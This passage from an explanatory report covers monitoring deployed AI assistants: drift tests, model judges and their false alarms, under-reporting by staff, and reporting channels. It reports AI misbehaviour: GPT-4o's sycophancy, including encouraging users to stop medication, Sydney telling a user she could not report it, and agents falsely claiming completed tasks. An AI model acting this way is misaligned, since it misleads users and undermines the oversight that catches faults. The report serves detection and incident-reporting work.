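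Much of this happened again seven months later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, and code quality fell.

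Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems at first. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to run broad tests after every change to its standing instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. Its response to the complaints also lost it goodwill, and Fortune (2026) reports that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company.

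### Drift tests and control charts

A drift test compares a measurable property of recent conversations with the baseline and raises an alert if the difference is larger than chance would explain. For inputs, the retailer could track the share of conversations about refunds. If it rises from 5% to 8%, customers may be asking about something new, such as a product recall, and the assistant may be answering questions nobody tested it on. For outputs, the retailer could track the length of replies, or how often the assistant passes a customer to a person.

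These tests don't need correct answers, and they can show changes that don't appear in accuracy scores. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven ways that agents fail in production. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while output variety fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

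However, a daily total can hide a small fault. Suppose the retailer's assistant correctly announces about 300 approved refunds a day. That number varies by about 17 (the square root of 300) by chance, so ten false announcements won't stand out. Yet a harmless update that makes every reply a little shorter will trigger a drift alert. An alert is therefore best treated as a reason to read some conversations.

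A control chart applies similar reasoning to a daily count of errors or complaints. It marks a limit that the count should rarely reach if nothing has changed. Suppose the retailer normally receives 4 refund complaints a day. If they arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k complaints in a day is e^(−4) × 4^k / k!. The standard deviation is the square root of 4, or 2. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 10. The chance of 10 or more complaints in a day is 0.81%, so the chart would give a false alarm on about three days a year.

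If false promises double the complaints to 8 a day, the chance of reaching 10 on any given day rises to only 28%. On average, the alarm will take three or four days to go off, and there is a 10% chance that it won't go off for a whole week. The retailer can lower the limit or add up the complaints over a week.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms a year | Chance of sounding within a week after complaints double |
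|---|---|---|
| 10 or more complaints in a day | 3 | 90% |
| 8 or more complaints in a day | 19 | Over 99% |
| 42 or more complaints in a week | 0.4 | 98% |

The weekly total is the best choice here unless a few days' delay would be dangerous. Real complaints come in clusters, for instance after a sale or a postal strike, so all three rules would give more false alarms than the table shows. False alarms also add up across charts, so with 20 independent charts like the one in the first row, the retailer would get more than one a week.

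A complaint chart can't detect a problem until enough customers complain. For the count to rise from 4 to 8, four of every ten customers who received a false promise have to complain, and many will wait for their card statement first. If the first complaints arrive after a month, the assistant will already have made about 300 false promises. The retailer could reduce the delay by charting something that happens sooner, such as how often support workers correct the assistant.

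### Reading a random sample

People can recognise a fault that nobody thought to define, but they can read only a small part of the traffic. How many conversations they need to read depends on the fault rate, p. A randomly chosen conversation has a 1 − p chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that n of them are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

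For a rate of 1 in 2,000, n is about 5,990. A team that reads 200 conversations a day would need 30 days, during which the assistant would make another 300 false promises. If the team reads only refund conversations, where the rate is 1 in 100, it needs to read 299 conversations and can finish on the second day. But it would then miss faults in other topics, so it makes sense to set aside part of the reading for a random sample of all conversations.

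The formula also assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they miss one in five, the 30 days become 37. A tired reader may well miss more, particularly if the fault is a fluent sentence that can be disproved only by checking the order system. Reviewers should therefore have the order record beside the conversation.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) draws on detailed reports of 22 silent failures over eight weeks in Wu's personal assistant, which is built from about 40 scheduled jobs and several language models. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output as an ordinary user eventually caught about 70% of them, while the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents.

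In one case, a malformed character led the system to store error messages where it normally kept summaries of notes. A language model then used the error messages to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.) The existing tests didn't detect the problem because each component had worked as designed.

Wu included only failures that automated tests had missed, on one system with one human operator, so the 70% can't be used to compare people with tests in general. A review of 15 of the incidents gives better evidence of what automated checks can do. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, but those added afterwards would wholly or largely block a repeat of 13. It seems sensible to have people look for new faults and write a rule for each one they find. But some rules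 may not work. Wu planted a fault that a new check should have caught, and only then discovered that 67 checks had run no code for months.

Manual review is still common. IHI reports that most health organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews rather than automated dashboards. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to sustain human review as the number of users grows, and some asked how to combine it with grading by models.

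### Model judges and false alarms

A model judge is a language model that grades or flags another system's outputs. It can read all 20,000 conversations a day and detect a promised refund even when the wording is "you'll have the money by Friday" instead of "refund". But because almost all the conversations are fine, even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If the judge catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag 9 of the 10 false promises and about 200 of the 19,990 good conversations. Only about one alert in 23 will be correct, and at a minute per alert, somebody will spend three and a half hours a day reading them.

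A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the judge's. About 8 true and 4 false alerts would remain, but the retailer would miss about two false promises a day instead of one.

| What the retailer checks | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Faults missed a day |
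|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations, one judge | 9 | 200 | 1 |
| All conversations, judge and independent second check | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| All conversations, second check repeats half of the judge's false alarms | 8 | 100 | 2 |
| Refund conversations only, one judge | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The third row shows why the assumption of independence matters, because two language models that read the same text with similar instructions may make the same mistake for the same reason. The last row does not depend on this assumption. If the retailer gives the judge only the 1,000 refund conversations, the retailer removes 95% of the false alarms and misses no more false promises about refunds than before.

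MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had many false alarms of this kind. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 2.5 million judge evaluations over six months, of which 140,000 reported a failure. A second model did not confirm 94% of those failures, although some of them may have been real, since the second model makes mistakes too. In another episode, a supplier upgraded the judge model, and the share of outputs that passed the test for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to spend time establishing that the outputs had not got worse. Organisations therefore need to log the judge's version as well as the assistant's.

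The company rewrote most of the judges' instructions so that the judges would report only clear and serious failures. It also chose a suitable judge model for each of 21 kinds of fault. For most kinds, it ran the judge three to five times on the same output and raised a flag only if every run reported a failure. The system stops at the first run that passes the output, so most outputs need about one run. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures.

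The system would probably do worse in ordinary use, because Rohlfs and colleagues adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the improvement. The severe failures were also deliberately obvious, so the results don't show how many moderate ones the stricter judges now miss. Requiring agreement between runs can mean missing real faults. If each run caught 90% of faults independently, all three runs would catch the same fault only 73% of the time, and all five only 59%. Runs of the same model probably agree more often than that, so they would miss fewer faults but also remove fewer false alarms. MagicSchool accepts more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms because these judges guide changes to the product, while a separate system handles urgent alerts. Rohlfs and colleagues say the same rule would be wrong for live moderation.

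The retailer might also use the flags to estimate how many false promises there are. If a judge flags a share q of all outputs, catches a share c of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the true fault rate is (q − f) / (c − f). The judge's 209 flags in 20,000 conversations make q about 1.045%. With the true f of 1%, the formula correctly gives about ten faults a day, but if the retailer believes f is 0.95%, it gives 21. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, staff would have to check about 150,000 good outputs by hand.

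*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that wrongly flagged good items are the main source of bias in estimates of rare violations. The system it describes prioritises reducing that error, and releases an estimate only if the model's results are close enough to the majority vote of three people. By contrast, most existing methods either treat a judge's verdict as the truth or apply rough corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

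### What judges can and cannot see

Judges are less reliable when a wrong output reads like a right one. An agent can write "Your refund is on its way" whether or not the order system approved the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this problem false success and examines it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with AI agents. The agents failed at their task in 1,730 of these conversations. In a little under half of the failures involving airlines or shops, the agent told the customer that it had completed the task. For telecoms the figure was only 3%, possibly because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though the three settings also differ in other ways.

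Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No model exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, and the models tended to accept confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in labelled conversations reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

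Advani also reports that, when each method flags a tenth of the conversations, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations used for the classifier but about 45% of those used for the judge. Flagging a tenth of the second group could find at most about 22% of its false successes, however good the judge was. The classifier still has the higher AUC score, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are. It needs local training, though, since its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's actions directly with the state of the system, as the retailer's approval-number rule does.

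The judges in that study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken both, and there is evidence that stronger models make better judges. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 detected bad behaviour more accurately than o3, and o3 more accurately than the older o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closer to those of human experts. Even a stronger judge can't detect that an approval number is missing if the retailer doesn't give it the order record.

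Sheahan used the judges to look for faults that nobody had defined, by searching ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset and then checking whether something the assistant did might explain the change. In one conversation, a user's request for a spreadsheet macro was ambiguous, and the assistant supplied one that deleted whole rows. The judge could identify the fault only because the user came back and reported the lost data.

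Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's written rules for its models. That makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but doubling a fault rate of 1 in 2,000 gives only 1 in 1,000. The method would probably also miss the retailer's fault, because a customer who has just heard that a refund is coming is likely to be pleased.

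Human checks are most important for safety. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends using LLM judges as a first pass and finds that their scores differ most from people's on safety. For retail conversations, a simple correction brought the judges' scores close to human ones, but it has to be worked out separately for each setting and measure.

### Alert fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

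People who receive many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Hospitals have long had this problem. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

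Epic had reached different results partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on another hospital's test to tell how well its own alerts worked.

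In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

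The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. To find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, similar to the retailer's 23 alerts for each false promise. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

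The score at which the alarm caught 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could easily have received far too many alerts or missed most of its cases. The same applies to a model judge, so the retailer has to use its own conversations to measure the judge's error rates before deciding which alerts to send to a person.

False alarms may not always make people less attentive. Rohlfs and colleagues cite research on product warnings which found that false alarms can make people more vigilant. But even a vigilant team can't use alerts it has no time to read, so it is sensible to start from the time available. If the retailer's support manager can spare half an hour a day, she can read about 20 alerts at a minute and a half each, which is enough to cover the 19 from the judge that reads only refund conversations.

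## Getting staff, users and outsiders to report

In one version of the retailer's refund problem, six support workers paid customers and closed their tickets in the same week. A report from any one of them could have ended the incident within days. People who notice an odd output stay silent for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, a report button won't help someone who thinks there is nothing to report.

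### Why people say nothing

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so they may treat a wrong answer as normal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the US space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986, describes how organisations get used to a fault. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttles had come back safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The first false promise may worry a support worker at the retailer, but by the tenth she may have seen that a small payment settles the matter and stopped thinking of it as a fault.

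Customers may also blame themselves for a strange answer. They often reword the question, and because a language model's answers vary, the second answer may well be fine, so they conclude that they asked badly the first time. A single experience is hard to judge anyway. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study whose participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know how it had treated other people.

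Others trust the system more than their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events the aid didn't point out and followed its wrong advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better. A support worker who sees the assistant promise a refund may similarly assume that it had access to an approval she can't see.

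Even people who are sure that something is wrong may expect no good to come of reporting it. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) describes research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who identifies fear and futility as the two main causes of silence at work. Some employees expect blame or punishment. Others have learned that nothing changes after they report, so promising not to punish them won't help. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), the most common reason employees gave for staying silent was a milder fear, that they would be seen in a bad light.

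The people who know most about a software fault are often those who built the system. Psychologists have long found that people pass on bad news less readily than good news. *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (Smith and Keil, 2003) applies this finding to software and explains why people who know a project is in trouble don't tell those who could change its direction. The engineer who wrote the retailer's update is well placed to notice that it causes false promises, but also has the most to lose by reporting it.

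### How much harm goes unreported in hospitals

Measuring under-reporting requires finding incidents without relying on reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's inspectorate, did this for hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). It took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors then reviewed 420 cases in full. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectorate asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event, and received answers about 293 of them.

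All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. Severity made little difference, as staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The 16 unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

Most of the unreported events were missed because staff saw nothing to report. Hospital administrators gave this explanation for 62% of all events in the sample. They thought that staff had seen no obvious error (12%), expected the harm as a side effect (12%), considered it minor (11%) or were used to it because it happened often (8%), among other reasons. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, and hospitals often focus their safety work on falls. But they reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, which are a common cause of harm.

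Another 25% of the events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. Even if staff had reported all of these, only 38% of the events would have been reported.

The study may understate fear as a cause, because these explanations came from administrators about two years after the events, and few nurses would tell an administrator that they had kept quiet out of fear. Some hospitals may also have lost or withheld reports, in which case the true share was higher than 14%.

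HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspectorate received answers about 266 events. Hospitals had missed 49% of them and captured 94, or 35%, while the rest were unclear. The earlier study's capture rate was 14%, but the second study also counted events that hospitals had found in ways other than staff reports. Hospitals found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time. The improvement may therefore come more from hospitals searching for harm than from staff reporting it.

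Hospitals again said that the most common reason for missing an event, accounting for 46% of those missed, was that staff did not consider it harm. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information, and 11 of those 17 had led to a change. Lean Blog takes this as a sign that hospital staff fail to report more because it seems futile than because they are afraid. That is plausible, since a nurse who sees that most reports lead nowhere has little reason to write another. But the study only asked hospitals for their reasons and did not test either explanation.

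The hospital rates do not apply directly to AI. Hospital staff are trained professionals, federal rules require their employers to track harm to patients, and a medical record usually documents what happened. None of this is true for an office worker using a chatbot, which suggests that an even smaller share of AI incidents would be reported. However, a report button in software can take seconds to use and can attach the evidence automatically. The reasons for not reporting apply to AI much better than the rates do, because "expected side effect" is very close to "AI sometimes gets things wrong".

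Suppose an organisation relied on staff alone to find AI incidents, and they noticed and reported 14% of those its systems had recorded. If the other links kept the same invented probabilities as before (0.9 for recording, 0.5 for correct judgement and 0.7 for escalation), 44 of 1,000 incidents would reach a decision-maker instead of 189.

### GPT-4o: a concern without a name

A concern can also reach the right people and change nothing, as happened before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they think). The automated tests and the user trial looked good, so the experts' impressions were the only reason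 to delay the update, and OpenAI released it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples online, including replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

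OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is people's impressions. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates before release.

The case does not show that testers' instincts are reliable, because OpenAI did not publish how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that stopped a release whenever a tester had a vague concern might release very little. Checking further would be less disruptive. If two of the retailer's testers dislike an update but can't say why, the owner could delay it for a day while the testers read 100 conversations to look for examples of what bothers them.

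OpenAI says it had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training the update. It believes this probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The ratings record whether someone liked an answer, and a customer who is told that her refund is coming will like that answer even if it is wrong. The retailer therefore needs a separate button for reporting wrong answers.

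### Sydney: complaints on a support forum

Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot drew complaints more than two months before its successor, Bing's new chatbot, became available worldwide. Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted a series of its replies on Microsoft's support forum, as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). When she warned the chatbot that she might report it, its answer included "You cannot report me to anyone".

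Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the support agent who answered didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. Microsoft released a preview of the new Bing in February 2023, and journalists and other users soon received similar replies from the chatbot. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, then wrote that a year of running Sydney in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

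Some Microsoft staff may have been working on the problem without Parakhin knowing of any complaints. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies, and a spokesperson said that the earlier tests had informed the work on Bing. Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, although they closely resemble those that others received in February.

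In the first week of the preview, 77% of users approved of the new Bing. Even with approval that high, a fault can badly affect a few people and go unnoticed. The public complaints were also easy to lose. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, and Gupta's thread survives only as an archived copy, according to Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023).

### Counting reports together

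The retailer's six support workers did solve six customers' problems. Dai, Raji and colleagues see the same weakness in the complaint database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. As far as the researchers know, patterns in the database have not led to enforcement or new laws, although academics have found worrying trends in it.

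Officials who use VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. They do not treat a single report as proof. Dai and colleagues want something similar for AI, with reports tied to a particular AI system, counted over time, and linked in advance to an action such as restoring an earlier version.

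They suggest that likes and reposts on social media provided this count for GPT-4o by showing how many people had the same complaint. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts led to magazine articles but to no comparably quick action. One likely reason is that restoring an old version would not have fixed the problem, but Dai and colleagues suspect that scattered personal stories also put less pressure on a company than a visible count. A fault that affects few people, or looks unremarkable in a screenshot, may never attract attention on social media.

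Counts have a weakness of their own, because some people report more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what one can still conclude. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. Dividing the first by the second shows how many reports each member sends compared with the average user. That number combines two things: how often members suffer harm, and how many reports they send for a given amount of harm. If members send at most b times as many reports per harm as the average user, then

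group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ b

In the researchers' example, a group appears in the reports 1.75 times as often as its size would predict, and b is 1.25. Its members then suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. This conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed b, which can't be determined from the reports.

Suppose that customers who paid with gift cards make up 10% of the retailer's refund conversations but 30% of the reports about refunds. Even if they are 1.5 times as likely as others to report a wrong answer, they receive wrong answers at least twice as often (3 ÷ 1.5). The engineers would then know where to look. But the 30% has to come from enough reports. With 30 reports, 9 would come from gift-card customers instead of the expected 3, and a share that high would occur by chance about once in 500 times.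 If the retailer examines 20 groups of that size, the chance that at least one looks this bad rises to as much as 4%, and it is higher still if the retailer checks again after every report.

The statistical tests in the paper correct for both problems. Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried them on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set the tests to flag any group whose share of the reports was more than double its share of vaccinated people. They ran the tests on the 2021 reports in the order they had arrived. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 530 reports, in May, the month regulators authorised vaccination at ages 12 to 15. Researchers had originally used far more data to confirm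 that both groups do have a raised risk.

The speed depended partly on the order in which reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the fastest test flagged a group within 100 reports every time, but the most cautious one did so only about 20 times. The researchers also knew in advance to look for myocarditis. And VAERS includes reports that manufacturers and health professionals must file by law, whereas a company's AI channel would depend mostly on volunteers. So the experiment shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to locate a known kind of harm, but finding an unknown kind will probably take longer.

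### A reporting procedure for the retailer

The retailer needs several entrances to one queue, since the people who might notice a fault work with different tools.

| Who notices | Where they report | What comes with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | "Report a wrong answer" button under every reply | The conversation, its number and an optional comment |
| Support worker | The same button in the ticketing tool | The ticket, the conversation and any payment |
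| Other employee | One internal address for anything odd about AI | Whatever the employee adds |
| Outsider who isn't a customer | Public form, and a script for phone staff | Contact details and any evidence |
| Employee who can't go through a manager | Head of internal audit | As much as the employee wishes to give |

Attaching the conversation automatically gives engineers the evidence they need and eases the conflict with privacy, provided the button's label makes clear that staff will read what customers send. Rao and colleagues list the burden that monitoring places on users as an open question, and one press with an optional comment keeps that burden small. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also recommends making reports easier to submit, though it is discussing reports to a regulator. It notes that no standards exist yet for reporting AI incidents,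 so the retailer has to design its own form.

Staff also need to know what to report. The health inspectorate recommended giving hospitals a list of reportable events, and the contrast between falls and catheters suggests that naming a kind of harm helps. But the inspectorate found in September 2025 that nursing homes had still failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Adverse Events*). A list can also discourage people from reporting other events if they think it is complete. In the 2012 study, administrators explained 9% of all the events by saying that they were not on the hospital's mandatory list. The retailer's list should therefore give examples, such as a promise without an approval number or another customer's address, followed by "or anything else that seems wrong". Someone else can decide later whether what staff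 reported was an incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to give affected third parties a way to report incidents. These people may have no account with the company and may never have heard of its AI system. A police officer who suspected that the Philadelphia homicide tip came from an AI model could not have told Anthropic, because the tip didn't name a sender. An AI agent that sends emails or fills in forms should therefore include its operator's name and a contact address. Support staff also need to be told where to forward anything about a chatbot. Microsoft's support agent did not have to understand Gupta's complaint to deal with it properly, as long as she knew where to send it.

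### Replies and overload

Replying to people is the most direct way to counter their sense that reporting is futile. The retailer could automatically confirm receipt of every report and, for reports from staff and outsiders, have a person write within two working days to explain what they found. "We checked, and the refund had an approval number" is a good enough answer. Once a month, the owner could also tell the support team which reports had led to a change.

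An open channel can easily receive more reports than anyone has time to read. Suppose 1 customer in 200 presses the button because a parcel is late or the assistant was unhelpful. That makes 100 reports a day, which take two and a half hours to read at a minute and a half each. If 1 in 20 customers who receive a false promise also presses it, the retailer gets one useful report every two days, among 200 others.

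A much larger share of support workers' reports would be about the false promises. Suppose customers contact them about four such promises a day, and they report two of these along with eight other concerns. One report in five is then about a false promise, and reading all ten takes a quarter of an hour. It makes sense for a person to read every report from staff and outsiders, and for software to sort the customers' reports by topic. Staff can then read the customers' reports about money, personal data or safety, plus a random sample of the rest. An alarm on the daily count can cover the reports that nobody reads.

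This sorting will sometimes miss a good report, but closing the channel or leaving a backlog would be worse, because people who get no answer stop reporting. Managers should also not set a target for fewer reports. Ten of the hospital administrators in the 2012 study said their data were sometimes hard to interpret, since a rise in reports can mean more harm or better reporting. If a team's reports double after the retailer introduces the button, better reporting is the more likely explanation, and if a manager complains about the increase, the team will soon report less.

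### Blame, anonymity and the line manager

Protection from blame has to be specific enough for people to rely on. The retailer could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, including a support worker who paid a refund in error or pasted a complaint into an unapproved chatbot. The promise would not cover deliberate harm or concealment. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which helped inspire Dai, Raji and colleagues, is a long-standing model for this. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

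Anonymous reporting better protects someone who doesn't trust such a promise. But investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, and the retailer can't send a reply. In a team of six, the details may still reveal who wrote the report. One person can also make a fault look common by sending 20 anonymous reports, so the retailer should count the separate conversations reported rather than the number of reports. Anonymity interferes less with finding patterns. The myocarditis tests, for example, needed only each person's age group and sex.

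A confidential channel, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but doesn't pass it on, is probably the best default for most staff reports. The form can also accept anonymous reports and issue a case number that lets the reporter return to read and answer questions. If staff send anonymous reports but no confidential ones, that suggests they don't fully trust the organisation.

None of this helps if the report goes to the person it is about. In Michigan, the head of the policy unit had advised against MiDAS's fraud rules, without effect. Windows Central, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Microsoft had tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board, and that an independent member of OpenAI's board learned of it only from an employee after a board meeting. That conversation happened by chance, and an employee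 less willing to approach a director might have told nobody.

At the retailer, the head of customer service owns the assistant and manages the support team. A support worker who thinks this manager is ignoring complaints about refunds needs someone else to report to, such as the head of internal audit, who can open a case without that manager's consent and whose bonus doesn't depend on the assistant. The law may require such a channel. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive obliges companies with 50 or more workers to provide a confidential internal channel and forbids retaliation. It covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, including consumer protection, so it might protect someone who reports false refund promises but not someone who reports that the assistant has become rude. The company must confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months. At ten false promises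 a day, the assistant would make about 900 in three months, so the retailer should give the head of internal audit a deadline of a few days.

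## Deciding which signals are incidents

Each day the retailer must review about 20 alerts from the model judge, ten reports from support workers and some of the hundred reports that customers send. Many concern late parcels or answers that turn out to be correct. Someone has to triage them, which means deciding which are incidents, how severe each incident is and who must act. In the invented example of 1,000 incidents, assessors misjudged half of those that reached them, the highest failure rate of any stage.

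### Six questions for every signal

It helps to ask the same questions in the same order each time.

1. Did an AI system contribute?
2. What harm occurred, or could have occurred?
3. How many people does it affect?
4. Is it continuing?
5. Can the organisation undo the harm?
6. Has it happened before?

In one ticket, a support worker wrote "bot told her she'd get her money back". The log contains the promise but no approval number, so the assistant contributed to the harm. The harm is £120 if the retailer honours the promise, or a misled customer if it doesn't. To find out how many people are affected, the assessor searches the log for other promises without approval numbers. The same version of the assistant is still running, so the fault is probably continuing. The retailer can undo most of the harm by paying. Five colleagues wrote similar tickets that week, so the problem is a fault in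 the update rather than a single misunderstanding.

An assessor who learns that a fault is continuing can ask the owner to switch off refund answers before the assessment is complete. The assessor won't be able to answer some questions on the form at first, and must not record "no" when the answer is unknown. It is better to estimate, assign a provisional severity and set a time to reassess.

### A severity scale with numbers in it

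The thresholds for an incident have to be things that whoever is on duty at the weekend can count or look up, because a word like "serious" is too vague to be much use to them. There is no standard scale to copy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compared existing frameworks and found that they define and classify incidents inconsistently.

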